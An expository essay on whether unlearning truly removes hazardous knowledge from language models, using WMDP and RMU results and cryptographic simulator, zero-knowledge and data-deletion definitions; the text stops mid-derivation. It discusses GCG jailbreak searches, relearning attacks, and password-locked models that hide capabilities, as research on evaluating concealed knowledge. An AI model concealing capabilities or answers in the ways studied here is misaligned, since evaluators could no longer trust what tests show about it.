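# Simulator definitions of "knowing nothing" and claims that a model has unlearned hazardous knowledge

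## What it means to claim that a model has forgotten something

Machine unlearning is the branch of machine learning that tries to remove something from a trained model, such as one person's records or a copyrighted book. In AI safety work, the target is usually hazardous knowledge, which is knowledge that would materially help someone cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A developer who applies such a method would like to claim that the knowledge is gone, but it is hard to say what that claim means or what would justify it. Cryptographers faced a similar difficulty in the 1980s, when they needed to define exactly what it means to learn nothing from an exchange. Their definition uses an imaginary program called a simulator.

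A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next word of a text. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly, over an enormous number of passages, to improve the model's predictions. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, perhaps to make the model more polite or better at law. Nobody writes a fact into a particular weight or can look one up there. A user who can only send prompts and read replies has black-box access to the model. Someone who has the weights has white-box access, and can also fine-tune the model further or inspect its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

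### Two aims under one name

The older aim is to delete personal data. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have companies erase their data, and machine learning researchers often take it to cover models trained on that data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that this reading is still disputed. Scrapping a whole model because one person out of many thousands has asked for erasure would be extreme, so researchers looked for ways to remove that person's influence and keep everything else.

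In this version of the problem, the data to be removed is called the forget set, and the training data that may keep its influence is called the retain set. The reference point is a control model trained from scratch, in the same way as the original but on the retain set alone, so the forget set cannot have influenced it. The unlearned model, produced by a method that takes less compute than retraining, should be as good as this control. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the strict form of the requirement. Because training involves chance, each procedure yields a probability distribution over possible weights. Exact unlearning requires the two distributions to be identical, so agreement on a finite list of prompts is not enough.

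Hazardous knowledge fits this picture much less well, because the developer has no list of the documents responsible. The ability to plan a dangerous synthesis may rest on thousands of papers and textbooks, most of them innocuous, and Xu and colleagues note that a conveniently assembled forget set can miss some of the records that contributed. Bogen and colleagues argue more strongly that removal applies to discrete pieces of data before training and cannot target a pattern that a model has learned across many of them, such as how to synthesize a toxic molecule. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, call privacy the most viable use of unlearning. They are much more doubtful about using it to control what a model can do, partly because the model may reconstruct a removed capability from harmless knowledge.

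Bogen and colleagues also distinguish removal, which changes what the model's weights contain, from suppression, which changes what appears in its output. Each can happen without the other. A filter that blocks certain replies only suppresses, and the model behind it may still contain everything it did before. A model retrained without any pictures of Spiderman might still draw something very like him, because models generalise.

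### The WMDP benchmark and RMU

Much of the work on hazardous knowledge uses one benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). It consists of 3,668 four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, so a model that guesses gets about 25% right. Publishing questions about how to build a weapon would be dangerous, so experts wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge, and dropped any that looked too sensitive. Li and colleagues kept 122 of the rejected biology questions as a private test. Models scored about as well on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that scores on the public questions reflect knowledge of the dangerous material.

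With the benchmark came an unlearning method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). A text passes through a model layer by layer, and at each layer every token *t* (a word or part of one) has its own vector of activations, written $M(t)$ below. RMU picks one layer and a random direction $\mathbf{u}$, which stays fixed throughout. It then fine-tunes the model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert^2 .$$

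The first term drives the activations on hazardous text toward a long vector with no meaningful direction, where $c$ sets the length. The second keeps the activations on ordinary text close to those of the original, frozen model, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Later layers then receive something close to noise instead of a usable representation of, say, a virology protocol. Li and colleagues used biology papers and filtered documents from GitHub as the forget set, and Wikitext, a general corpus, as the retain set. They did not train on the WMDP questions themselves.

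They applied RMU to three open models and measured accuracy before and after, with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, as the check on general ability:

| Model | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

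Judged by test scores, this result is impressive. Accuracy on hazardous questions falls most of the way to chance and general ability hardly changes, although the method also unintentionally lowers scores in introductory virology and computer security.

It is less clear what has happened inside the model. The loss is computed from activations and does not require the information to be removed from the weights. Li and colleagues found that updating three adjacent layers was enough, so every other layer of the unlearned model is the same as in the original. This makes it possible that the facts survive but does not prove it, since the unchanged layers may be useless without the original versions of the other three.

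Li and colleagues tested in two ways whether the knowledge was still in the model. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to pick out the right answer from the model's activations rather than its output. At every layer, these did only slightly better than chance. They also ran GCG, an automated search for a string of text that overcomes a model's refusals. It succeeded against the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but against the unlearned version it had yielded only gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours on one graphics processor. This was a qualitative test on just two prompts. They did not claim that the unlearning would hold if someone with the weights fine-tuned the model again, and such a relearning attack does bring much of the knowledge back.

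### Three claims that sound alike

A score of 31.2% is equally consistent with a model that lacks the knowledge and one that has it but gives wrong answers anyway. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks what a malicious user would need. That inference is fair for an ordinary model, because its developers trained it to answer as well as it could. It is much weaker after unlearning, which trains the model to do badly on exactly this subject.

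Other results show how narrow the change in behaviour can be. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that unlearned models made many errors on the questions used for the unlearning, but far fewer on differently worded questions about the same content. *ShadowBench* (2026) reports a version of the Qwen model in which unlearning had suppressed direct recall of the target. The model still scored between 58% and 69% on questions that approach the target by association, and its reasoning traces still identified the target.

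So a developer who announces that a model has forgotten something could be making any of three claims.

The claim that a model does not say something hazardous applies only to a particular list of prompts, and anyone with black-box access can check it by running them. The claim is true even if the model simply refuses to answer, but Xu and colleagues observe that refusal alone does not establish that the knowledge has been removed.

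When evaluators say they could not extract knowledge from a model, they mean that specific attempts failed, using particular probes, a certain number of GCG steps and a certain amount of fine-tuning. The result depends on the attackers' skill and budget as much as on the model.

"It is not there" covers every attempt that anyone could make, including the ones nobody has thought of.

A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), sorts unlearning into similar levels, from suppressed behaviour through weakened internal representations to true forgetting, which would hold even against an attacker with the weights. It places most gradient-based methods at the lowest level and calls the highest an open challenge. But its levels describe the model's state, whereas the three claims differ in the evidence they need. A model could have truly forgotten something while its developer had only enough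 evidence for the first claim.

Even with good tools, it is easy to treat support for the second claim as support for the third. A model hiding an answer and a model that never had it can give the same wrong output, so Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, examines the model's activations. The method borrows from a forensic test in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among decoys and watches for a stronger reaction. Here the reaction is a pattern in the activations on each answer option. When a prompt instructed models to conceal answers they had, the readout identified the right option with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87 across eight models, against 0.28 to 0.40 for questions whose answers they did not have. After unlearning with RMU or a similar method, accuracy fell to the level found on questions the model had never been able to answer. Dingeto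 calls this erasure, but defines erasure to mean that no prompt, password or trigger can bring the capability back without a change to the weights. Dingeto also acknowledges that light fine-tuning can restore some of the capability and that a model trained to evade the readout can defeat it, so on the scale above this is a strong instance of "we could not get it out".

### Why a failed search shows so little

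In cryptography, a machine is defined to know something if an efficient program, called a knowledge extractor, can obtain it by working with the machine. "Efficient" means, roughly, that the running time does not grow too quickly with the size of the problem. Unlike an ordinary conversation partner, the extractor can run the machine up to some point, record the reply, rewind it to an earlier state and try a different question. Someone with white-box access to a language model can do this and more.

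One successful extractor is enough to show that the knowledge is present, provided that the extractor did not supply the answer itself. Fine-tuning a model on the answers and then reading them back, for example, does not show that the model already knew them. A failed extractor shows only that one program failed within one budget. Researchers build password-locked models, for instance, by training them to answer properly when the prompt contains a password and badly otherwise. If the password is long and random, a tester with black-box access could ask questions for years and see only bad answers, even though anyone with the password could access the full capability with a single prompt.

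Knowledge is present in a model if some extractor can recover it, so a single example proves presence. Proving absence would require showing that every extractor fails, and no number of failed attempts can show that. Better attacks would not solve this problem, because it is a logical one.

One can support a claim of forgetting by exhibiting a simulator, without having to test every possible extractor. The simulator is an efficient program that never had the hazardous knowledge but produces an imitation that no efficient observer can tell apart from the unlearned model. Suppose an efficient extractor, perhaps one nobody has invented yet, could get a hazardous recipe from the real model but not from the imitation. Running it and checking for the recipe would then tell the two apart, which contradicts the assumption that no efficient observer can. So any efficient extractor does about equally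 well on the imitation, and whatever it obtains, it could have obtained without the model.

One program therefore covers all extractors. The definition still makes a universal claim, in the phrase "no efficient observer can tell apart", but cryptographers can often support that claim with a proof or with an assumption about a mathematical problem they believe to be hard.

### Telling two coins apart

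That phrase has an exact meaning, which two coins can illustrate. Coin A is fair, and coin B lands heads 60% of the time. Someone secretly picks one, tosses it and shows the result to a distinguisher, an algorithm that must guess which coin was tossed by answering 0 for A or 1 for B.

With a single toss, the best it can do is to answer 1 on heads. It then answers 1 with probability 0.6 when the coin is B and 0.5 when the coin is A. The difference, 0.1, is its advantage:

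$$\text{Adv}(D) = \bigl|\Pr[D(B)=1] - \Pr[D(A)=1]\bigr| .$$

An algorithm that always answers 1, or that ignores the toss and guesses at random, has an advantage of 0. One that is always right has an advantage of 1. An advantage of 0.1 means being right 55% of the time when both coins are equally likely, which is only slightly better than guessing. But if the distinguisher sees 100 tosses and answers 1 when at least 56 are heads, it answers 1 about 82% of the time for coin B and about 14% of the time for coin A, an advantage of nearly 0.7.

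Suppose instead that coin B's bias toward heads is only one part in a trillion. The coins still differ, but a distinguisher would need roughly a trillion trillion tosses to notice. At a billion tosses a second, that would take tens of millions of years. Two objects are indistinguishable relative to a class of distinguishers when no distinguisher in the class has more than a tiny advantage in telling them apart.

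Limits on computing can have the same effect even when the difference is large. Suppose coin B is replaced with a program that stretches a short secret key into a long string of heads and tails. An observer with unlimited time could try every possible key to see whether one reproduces the string, and would almost never be fooled. Cryptographers believe that if the program is well designed, no efficient observer gains more than a tiny advantage over guessing. The two sources are then *computationally* indistinguishable.

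A benchmark is a distinguisher of this kind. The tester receives either the unlearned model or a control model and answers 1 if the biology score is above 28%. If this tester has only a small advantage, another tester might still have a large one. Zephyr's 31.2% should also be compared with the control model's score, not with the 25% expected from guessing. A control model trained on plenty of ordinary biology and nothing from the forget set might beat guessing too, so we would need its score to tell whether Zephyr's six extra points are a residue of hazardous knowledge. A large advantage doesn't always indicate a residue either. Under the GCG attack, the unlearned Yi-34B produced gibberish, where a control model would presumably have produced a fluent wrong answer. A tester could tell the two apart by checking for gibberish, without recovering any facts.

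## How a simulator defines learning nothing

Cryptographers studying encryption introduced the comparison between what an observer receives and an imitation made without the secret. Their observer is an eavesdropper who receives only the encrypted message.

In 1984, Goldwasser and Micali's *Probabilistic Encryption* set a condition for secure encryption that cryptographers now call semantic security. Whatever an efficient program can compute about a message from its encryption, some efficient program must be able to compute without the encryption. The condition doesn't require that an eavesdropper be unable to say anything true about the message. Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, a tutorial on definitions of this kind, explains that no scheme could meet that requirement, because the eavesdropper may know in advance that the message is in English, and encryption can't take that knowledge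 away.

To show that a scheme meets this condition, Lindell builds the second program out of the first. The second program encrypts a row of zeros as long as the real message, runs the eavesdropper's program on the result, and outputs whatever that program outputs. If the eavesdropper did noticeably better with the real encryption, its success rate could be used to tell encrypted text from encrypted zeros, which a good scheme prevents. Knowing that the message is in English helps equally in both cases, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

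### The definition

Unlike an eavesdropper, a participant in a conversation can choose questions to draw something out. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, studied conversations in which one party, the prover, convinces another, the verifier, that a statement is true. The prover often knows something that shows why it is true, such as the solution to a puzzle, and wants to keep that secret. On their account, a message conveys knowledge if it contains the result of a computation that the recipient could not have carried out. A hundred random bits convey information but no knowledge, because the recipient could have tossed a hundred coins. They give the example of a reporter deciding whether to phone a police officer about a crime. The reporter has no reason to call if they can type out conversations just like the ones the call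 would yield.

The definition that follows from this is that a protocol is zero-knowledge if, for every efficient verifier, there is an efficient simulator, without the prover's secret, whose output is indistinguishable from the verifier's view whenever the statement is true. Writing $V^*$ for the verifier, $S$ for the simulator, $x$ for the statement and $L$ for the set of true statements, this is

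$$\forall V^*\;\exists S\;\forall x\in L:\quad S(x)\approx \mathrm{View}_{V^*}(x).$$

"Every efficient verifier" includes verifiers that ignore the rules and send messages chosen to trick the prover. The only limit is on running time, which must not exceed some fixed power of the statement's length. Because the definition covers all such verifiers, zero-knowledge is a property of the prover's behaviour alone.

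The simulator must exist, though nobody has to run it. Each verifier can have a different simulator, but that simulator must work for every true statement. If each statement could have its own simulator, the definition would rule nothing out, because some program always has that statement's secret written into it.

The simulator also has to work only when the statement is true, since its truth is the one thing the prover means to convey.

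The verifier's view includes its own coins as well as the messages. The 1989 journal version of *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) gives an example of why this matters. The verifier picks a random number, squares it, and sends the remainder after dividing by $n$, a number that both sides know is not prime. The prover sends back a random square root of what it received. The messages alone are easy to imitate, by picking the root first and then squaring it, so the protocol would count as harmless if the view left out the coins. But suppose that $n$ is 15 and the verifier picked 2 and sent 4. The numbers 2, 7, 8 and 13 all have squares that leave remainder 4. If the prover returns 7, the verifier adds its own 2 to get 9, and finds that 9 and 15 share the factor 3. This works for two of the four roots, and for a number hundreds of digits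 long it would give the verifier factors that it has no known efficient way to find.

The standard view also omits how long the prover took to reply, as Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson point out in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*. If delays depend on the secret, a real verifier that times the replies may learn something the simulator never had to imitate.

The grade of zero-knowledge determines how closely the simulator's output must match the view. In the perfect grade, the two have the same probability distribution, so no distinguisher has any advantage. The statistical grade allows a tiny difference between the distributions. Goldwasser and colleagues compare a source of random strings with one that never produces the string of all zeros and produces the string of all ones twice as often as the random source does. For strings of 100 bits, even a distinguisher with unlimited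 time has an advantage of only $2^{-100}$ from one sample. In the computational grade, the distributions can be very different, as long as no efficient distinguisher has more than a tiny advantage.

"Tiny" here means that as the statement's length $n$ grows, the advantage must eventually fall below $1/n$, $1/n^2$, and every other such power. The definition does not specify how large $n$ must be before this happens, so a practical system needs a separate estimate of the advantage at the length it uses.

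### A simulator for Schnorr's protocol

In a protocol by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr, a prover tries to show that it has a secret exponent without revealing it. The protocol is small enough to work through by hand, and *On Σ-protocols* (Damgård, 2010) uses it as the model for a family of protocols.

All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime $p$, here 23. The base is $g=2$, whose powers repeat every 11 steps because $2^{11}=2048$ leaves remainder 1. The prover's secret is $x=7$, and everyone knows $y=g^x=128$, which leaves remainder 13. A session has three messages:

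1. The prover picks a random $r$ from 0 to 10 and sends $t=g^r$.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge $c$, here a number from 0 to 7.
3. The prover sends $s=r+cx$, reduced to its remainder after division by 11.

The verifier accepts if $g^s=t\cdot y^c$. An honest prover always passes, because $g^{r+cx}=g^r\cdot(g^x)^c$.

The simulator doesn't have 7, so it works backwards. It picks the challenge and the answer first, say $c=3$ and $s=5$, and then looks for a first message that makes them fit:

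$$t=g^s\cdot y^{-c}=2^5\cdot 13^{-3}=9\cdot 2=18 .$$

$2^5=32$ leaves 9, and $13^3$ leaves 12. Dividing by 12 is the same as multiplying by 2, since $12\cdot2=24$ leaves 1. The check then holds because $g^s$ is 9 and $t\cdot y^c=18\cdot12=216$ also leaves 9.

A real prover could have produced the same transcript. If it had picked $r=6$, it would have sent $2^6=64$, which leaves 18, and answered the challenge 3 with $6+21=27$, which leaves 5 after division by 11. The simulator also matches the whole distribution of transcripts. A real session has 8 possible challenges and 11 possible values of $r$, and for any given challenge each $r$ leads to a different $s$, so there are 88 equally likely transcripts. The simulator picks one of 8 challenges and one of 11 answers, which produces the same 88 transcripts with the same probabilities. A verifier that follows the rules therefore gains nothing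 from the session.

That result depends on the verifier choosing $c$ independently of $t$. Suppose a verifier instead sets $c$ to the remainder of $t$ after division by 8. It would answer $t=18$ with the challenge 2, never 3, so the simulated transcript above could not occur in a session with this verifier. A distinguisher that checks this rule would answer 1 on every real transcript but on only one in eight simulated ones, an advantage of 7/8. The backwards simulator therefore establishes only honest-verifier zero-knowledge.

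In some protocols, a dishonest verifier can learn something that an honest one would not. Goldwasser and colleagues describe one in which the prover shows that a number $y$ is not a square modulo $m$, meaning that no square leaves the remainder $y$ after division by $m$. The verifier sends a list in which each entry is either a random square or a random square multiplied by $y$, and the prover says which is which. An honest verifier already has the answers because it built the list that way. A dishonest one can put 42 in the list and find out whether 42 is a square modulo $m$, which it may have had no efficient way to compute.

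### Rewinding a dishonest verifier

To handle verifiers that break the rules, the simulator can run the verifier's program, rewind it and try again. Goldreich and colleagues use this technique for a protocol about graphs. A graph is a set of numbered points with lines between some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. For example, let $G_0$ have lines 1–2 and 2–3, and let $G_1$ have lines 1–3 and 3–2. Swapping the numbers 2 and 3 turns $G_0$ into $G_1$. The renumbering is easy to find with three points, but nobody has an efficient method that works for every pair of large graphs.

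The prover has a secret renumbering that takes $G_0$ to $G_1$ and wants to show only that one exists. It renumbers $G_1$ at random and sends the result, $H$, to the verifier, which replies with a random bit. If the bit is 1, the prover must show how to renumber $G_1$ to get $H$, so it sends the random renumbering it just used. If the bit is 0, it must show how to renumber $G_0$ to get $H$, so it sends the secret renumbering combined with the random one. If the two graphs were not isomorphic, $H$ could match at most one of them, and the prover would fail at least half the time. After 20 rounds, the chance that a false claim would go undetected is less than one in a million.

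Now take any verifier $V^*$, such as one that asks for 1 whenever $H$ has a line between points 1 and 2. The simulator guesses the bit that $V^*$ will send. It makes $H$ by randomly renumbering $G_0$ if it guessed 0, or $G_1$ if it guessed 1, then gives $H$ to $V^*$ and reads the reply. If the guess was right, the simulator has the renumbering that $V^*$ asked for, and records the round. If the guess was wrong, it returns $V^*$ to its state before receiving $H$ and tries again with a new guess and a new random renumbering. Lindell compares this to restoring a snapshot of a virtual machine, which then continues with no trace of what happened after the snapshot.

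The guess is right exactly half the time, however $V^*$ chooses its bit. In the three-point example, a random renumbering of either graph is a path whose middle point is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, so $H$ doesn't reveal which graph it came from. The same holds for any two isomorphic graphs. The simulator therefore needs two tries per round on average. Throwing away the failed attempts doesn't favour any particular $H$, so the recorded rounds have exactly the same distribution as real ones, which makes the protocol perfect zero-knowledge even against dishonest verifiers.

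The simulator also relies here on the statement being true. If the graphs were not isomorphic, $H$ would match only the graph it came from. A verifier able to recognise that graph could always ask for the other one, and the simulator would never finish.

The simulator needs two tries per round on average, but an unlucky run can take longer. Stopping it after 100 tries in a round would give it a $2^{-100}$ probability of failing in that round, and the grade would drop from perfect to statistical.

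Rewinding works here because there is so little to guess. It would also work for the toy version of Schnorr's protocol, where guessing one of eight challenges takes eight tries on average. Real systems use far longer challenges so that a cheating prover cannot guess them. An internet specification published by the RFC Editor gives 160 bits as an example, and guessing a challenge of that length would take about $10^{48}$ tries. Damgård therefore says that the protocol is not known to be zero-knowledge. No efficient simulator for dishonest verifiers is known, and one of those verifiers might be able to extract the secret, perhaps after many sessions.

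The same obstacle appears when a prover runs many short rounds at once to save time. Lindell explains this with a protocol for colouring a graph. The prover knows how to give each point one of three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. In each round it shuffles the colours, seals each point's colour in a digital envelope, and opens the two envelopes at the ends of a line the verifier names. The verifier sees only two different random colours. The simulator guesses which line the verifier will name, puts two different colours at its ends and seals zeros everywhere else. An observer with unlimited time could break open the remaining envelopes and find zeros where a real prover would have put colours, so the protocol is zero-knowledge only in the computational grade. Goldreich and colleagues used colouring to show that every statement with a short, easily checked proof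 also has a zero-knowledge proof, provided that secure encryption exists.

If the prover sends all the rounds together, the simulator has to guess every line in advance, and its chance of success is negligible. Lindell reports a theorem by Goldreich and Krawczyk that no simulator that treats the verifier as a black box can handle this version, unless the underlying problem is easy. The theorem doesn't by itself prove that the protocol leaks anything. When Lindell wrote in 2017, cryptographers had neither an attack nor a simulator for it, and he insisted that the lack of an attack was no reason to call it secure. Holmgren, Lombardi and Rothblum later showed, in *Fiat-Shamir via List-Recoverable Codes* (2021), that running the rounds together does not preserve zero-knowledge, assuming that the standard learning with errors problem is hard. Goldreich and Kahan had already avoided the problem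 by changing the protocol so that the verifier must seal its choices before the prover seals any colours. The simulator can let the verifier open its choices once, rewind, and prepare envelopes to match them.

### Why faked transcripts do not break the proof

A simulator that lacks the secret can still produce a transcript that passes every check, because it chooses $c$ before $t$ or rewinds the verifier until it gets a convenient question. The transcript does not show how it was produced. In a live session, a cheating prover must send $t$ before it sees $c$, and it cannot rewind a verifier on another computer.

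A cheat using the simulator's method could prepare $t=18$ and $s=5$ and hope that the verifier sends the challenge 3. In the toy version, this works one time in eight. If the verifier sends 4 instead, the right answer is $6+28=34$, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11, and the cheat cannot compute it from what it has prepared.

A prover that could answer both challenges could also compute the secret. Subtracting the two answers removes $r$ and leaves

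$$s-s'=(c-c')\,x,\qquad 5-1=(3-4)\,x,$$

so $x=-4$, which is the same as 7 when the powers repeat every 11 steps. This gives a knowledge extractor of the kind described earlier. It runs the prover, records an answer, rewinds it to the point just after it sent $t$, and asks a different question. Damgård proves that an extractor built on this idea works on any prover that passes noticeably more often than a lucky guess would allow. Rewinding the verifier thus shows that the session gives nothing away, and rewinding the prover shows that the prover really has the secret.

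A recorded session with an honest verifier therefore convinces nobody else. The verifier has good reason to believe the prover because it chose the challenge itself, after receiving $t$. A third party who sees only 18, 3 and 5 cannot rule out that the verifier made them up with the simulator.

### What the observer brings to the conversation

In the 1985 definition, the verifier starts with only the statement. Real observers have usually read other things or talked to the same prover before. *Definitions and Properties of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* (Goldreich and Oren, 1994) explains two problems this causes. Running several zero-knowledge protocols one after another should reveal nothing, but under the original definition it can reveal something. Cryptographers also use these proofs as steps in larger protocols, where a dishonest verifier can base its questions on information from earlier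 steps.

Suppose a prover follows a safe protocol, except that it reveals its secret to anyone who sends the right password. Each statement has a different password, which no efficient program can compute from the statement. This prover could pass under the 1985 definition, because an efficient verifier that starts with only the statement almost never sends the password, so the simulator can ignore that case. But a verifier that got the password from another source could use it to obtain the secret. A password-locked language model poses a similar problem for a tester who tries only ordinary prompts.

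The remedy is to give the verifier an extra string $z$, its auxiliary input, and to give the simulator the same string:

$$\forall V^*\;\exists S\;\forall x\in L\;\forall z:\quad S(x,z)\approx \mathrm{View}_{V^*}(x,z).$$

The prover with the password now fails the definition, because when $z$ is the password, the real view contains the secret, and a simulator given the same password would have to find the secret by itself. Goldreich and Oren prove that, under the new definition, a sequence of zero-knowledge protocols is still zero-knowledge. They credit several groups with noticing the problem independently, including Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, whose 1989 version includes the extra input. They also show that a protocol meets the stronger definition if one simulator can handle every verifier by treating it as a black box, as the graph simulator does. Every zero-knowledge proof known at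 the time had such a simulator.

The phrase "zero-knowledge" alone therefore leaves much unspecified. Block (2026) counts roughly 24 versions in the lecture slides *CS 594*. They differ in which of three grades they meet, whether the verifier is honest or dishonest, whether there is auxiliary input, and which of two standards sets how hard it must be to prove a false statement. According to Block, the phrase ordinarily implies only the computational grade and protection against honest verifiers.

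The auxiliary input $z$ can be any string, including the secret itself. In that case, the verifier has the secret both before and after the session, and the simulator can imitate the session because it has the secret too. The definition limits only what the verifier gains from the conversation, not what it already had or could have computed alone.

In the toy version of Schnorr's protocol, everyone knows that $y=13$ and there are only 11 exponents to try, so anyone can find 7 by hand in a few minutes. The protocol is still perfectly zero-knowledge for an honest verifier, who could have found 7 without talking to the prover. In practice, the size of the numbers protects $x$, under the separate assumption that recovering an exponent is hard. If someone published most of the digits of a real secret, the simulator would work as well as before, and a verifier might find the remaining digits without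 the prover's help.

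## Definitions of data deletion that use a simulator

A company that tells a former user it has kept nothing about them faces much the same difficulty as a prover who claims to have revealed nothing. In *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020) asked how an honest company could know whether its deletion procedures work. Shafi Goldwasser had helped define zero-knowledge in 1985. Erasing a file may leave traces. If the company stores files side by side, the gap can show the missing file's size and perhaps its owner. The company may also have used the file before erasing it, for instance to train a model that memorised part of it.

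### A run in which the user stays silent

Garg and colleagues require a deletion to leave the world as it would have been if the user had never sent the data. Their definition models three parties as programs. The *data collector* $X$ runs the service. The *deletion requester* $Y$ sends data to the collector and eventually asks it to delete all of that data. The *environment* $Z$ represents everyone else, including ordinary users and anyone trying to expose the service's failures, and it may tell the requester what to do and when.

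In the real run, the requester sends its data and has second thoughts. In the ideal run, a silent requester takes its place and sends nothing at all. At the end of each run, we record the collector's state, which is the contents of its working memory, together with the environment's view. The collector is deletion-compliant if, for every efficient requester and environment, no distinguisher has more than a tiny advantage in telling the two records apart:

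$$(\mathrm{state}_X,\ \mathrm{view}_Z)_{\text{real}}\;\approx\;(\mathrm{state}_X,\ \mathrm{view}_Z)_{\text{ideal}} .$$

Like zero-knowledge, the definition has perfect, statistical and computational versions. The ideal run takes the place of a separate simulator because it produces a state and a view without the data.

The state has to match because deleted data should not remain in the collector's memory. The view has to match because the collector cannot take back what it has already told other people. The two also have to match jointly. If the collector scrambled a record with a random key, gave the scrambled version to a partner and kept the key, the key and the scrambled version would each look like noise alone, but anyone with both could recover the record.

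Even a simple storage service can fail this standard. Suppose users can store a value, such as a date of birth, and later look it up or delete it. A program that only marks entries as "deleted" could answer every lookup correctly while still keeping all the data in memory. Garg and colleagues therefore use a history-independent data structure, whose layout in memory depends only on its current contents and not on the insertions and deletions that produced them. A list that is always kept in alphabetical order has this property.

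Even if deletion leaves the service's memory clean, someone who knows Alice's username could look up her entry before she deletes it. The environment's view would then include her data in the real run but not in the ideal one. To prevent this, the service returns a long random password for each new entry and requires it for every lookup and deletion. The environment then sees Alice's data only if it guesses the password, and Garg and colleagues prove that this service meets the statistical version of the definition.

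A collector can sometimes comply with a deletion request without doing anything. An algorithm is differentially private if changing one person's record hardly changes the probability of any output. A parameter $\varepsilon$ limits the change, and for small $\varepsilon$ a distinguisher's advantage is at most about $\varepsilon$. A research group that publishes a differentially private summary of its volunteers' data can therefore keep the summary unchanged when one volunteer withdraws.

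If the group always computed the summary on receiving the 1,000th record, the environment could send 999 and see whether Alice's record triggered the computation. Garg and colleagues therefore have the collector pick the trigger at random from $\lambda$ possible values, where $\lambda$ is a security parameter that also sets the length of the passwords. The advantage is then at most $\varepsilon+1/\lambda$, plus a negligible term. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\lambda=1000$, that is about 0.011. This is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, since $1/\lambda$ shrinks too slowly, so they state it as an error bound. For $k$ users who act independently, the bound is $k$ times as large.

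The definition also has to limit what the requester can do. Suppose Alice registers under her real name, and the service uses a secret key to compute a pseudonym from it and assigns her that pseudonym. She opens a second account using the pseudonym as her name, then deletes the first. The service still holds the pseudonym and could work back from it to her real name, but it cannot know that the accounts are connected. So that the service isn't blamed in such cases, the definition forbids the requester to send messages to the environment and requires the requester to delete everything it sent. Alice's case then counts only if she deletes both accounts.

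### A simulator for what the service remembers

Under this definition, no service that shows one user's posts to another can comply, because anyone who has read a post has a different view from the one they would have had if its author had stayed silent. In *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, Godin and Lamontagne object that the definition mixes up two things users might want, privacy from other people and deletion by the service. They call the earlier definition *strong* deletion-compliance and propose a *weak* one that covers deletion alone.

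They take the idea directly from zero-knowledge, but their simulator has to produce the collector's state instead of a verifier's view. If it can, the collector kept nothing after the deletion. The simulator $S$ receives only the environment's view of its dealings with the collector, and there is no ideal run:

$$(\mathrm{state}_X,\ \mathrm{view}_Z)\;\approx\;(S(\mathrm{view}_Z),\ \mathrm{view}_Z).$$

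One simulator has to work for every requester and every environment. The distinguisher also sees the view, so the simulator has to produce a state that fits what the other users saw. The collector may still have information about Alice, but only what it could have obtained from its dealings with everyone else.

A made-up service illustrates how much the two definitions differ. On request, the service draws a random string as a ticket, adds it to a sorted list and raises a count by one. It replies with the ticket and a bit indicating whether the count is now odd or even. When someone returns a ticket, the service removes it from the list and lowers the count by one.

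Suppose Alice takes a ticket, Bob takes one, and Alice returns hers. Bob's ticket comes with "even", because the count was 2 when he got it. At the end, the list contains only his ticket and the count is 1. If Alice had never come, the service would have ended up in the same state, but Bob would have seen "odd". A distinguisher that reads this bit has an advantage of 1, so the service fails the strong definition even though its memory holds nothing about Alice.

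The service meets the weak definition. The simulator goes through Bob's messages in order, adds each ticket he received to a list, removes each one he returned, and outputs the sorted list and its length. It can ignore the odd-or-even bit. The output matches the service's real state unless a ticket in Bob's messages is the same as one that Alice held, and the chance of that is negligible with long random tickets.

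The same approach works for a public message board that stores posts in a history-independent list. The simulator adds the other users' posts and carries out their deletions without needing Alice's posts. Godin and Lamontagne prove more generally that a collector built only from history-independent data structures is weakly compliant if it is deterministic after some random setup that other users can't observe.

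They also show how privacy closes the gap between the definitions. Suppose a collector meets the weak definition with error $\varepsilon_1$, meaning that no distinguisher's advantage exceeds $\varepsilon_1$. Suppose too that the environment's views in the real and ideal runs differ by at most $\varepsilon_2$. Then the collector meets the strong definition with error $2(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2)$. Writing $R$ and $I$ for the real and ideal runs, the proof goes through two intermediate pairs:

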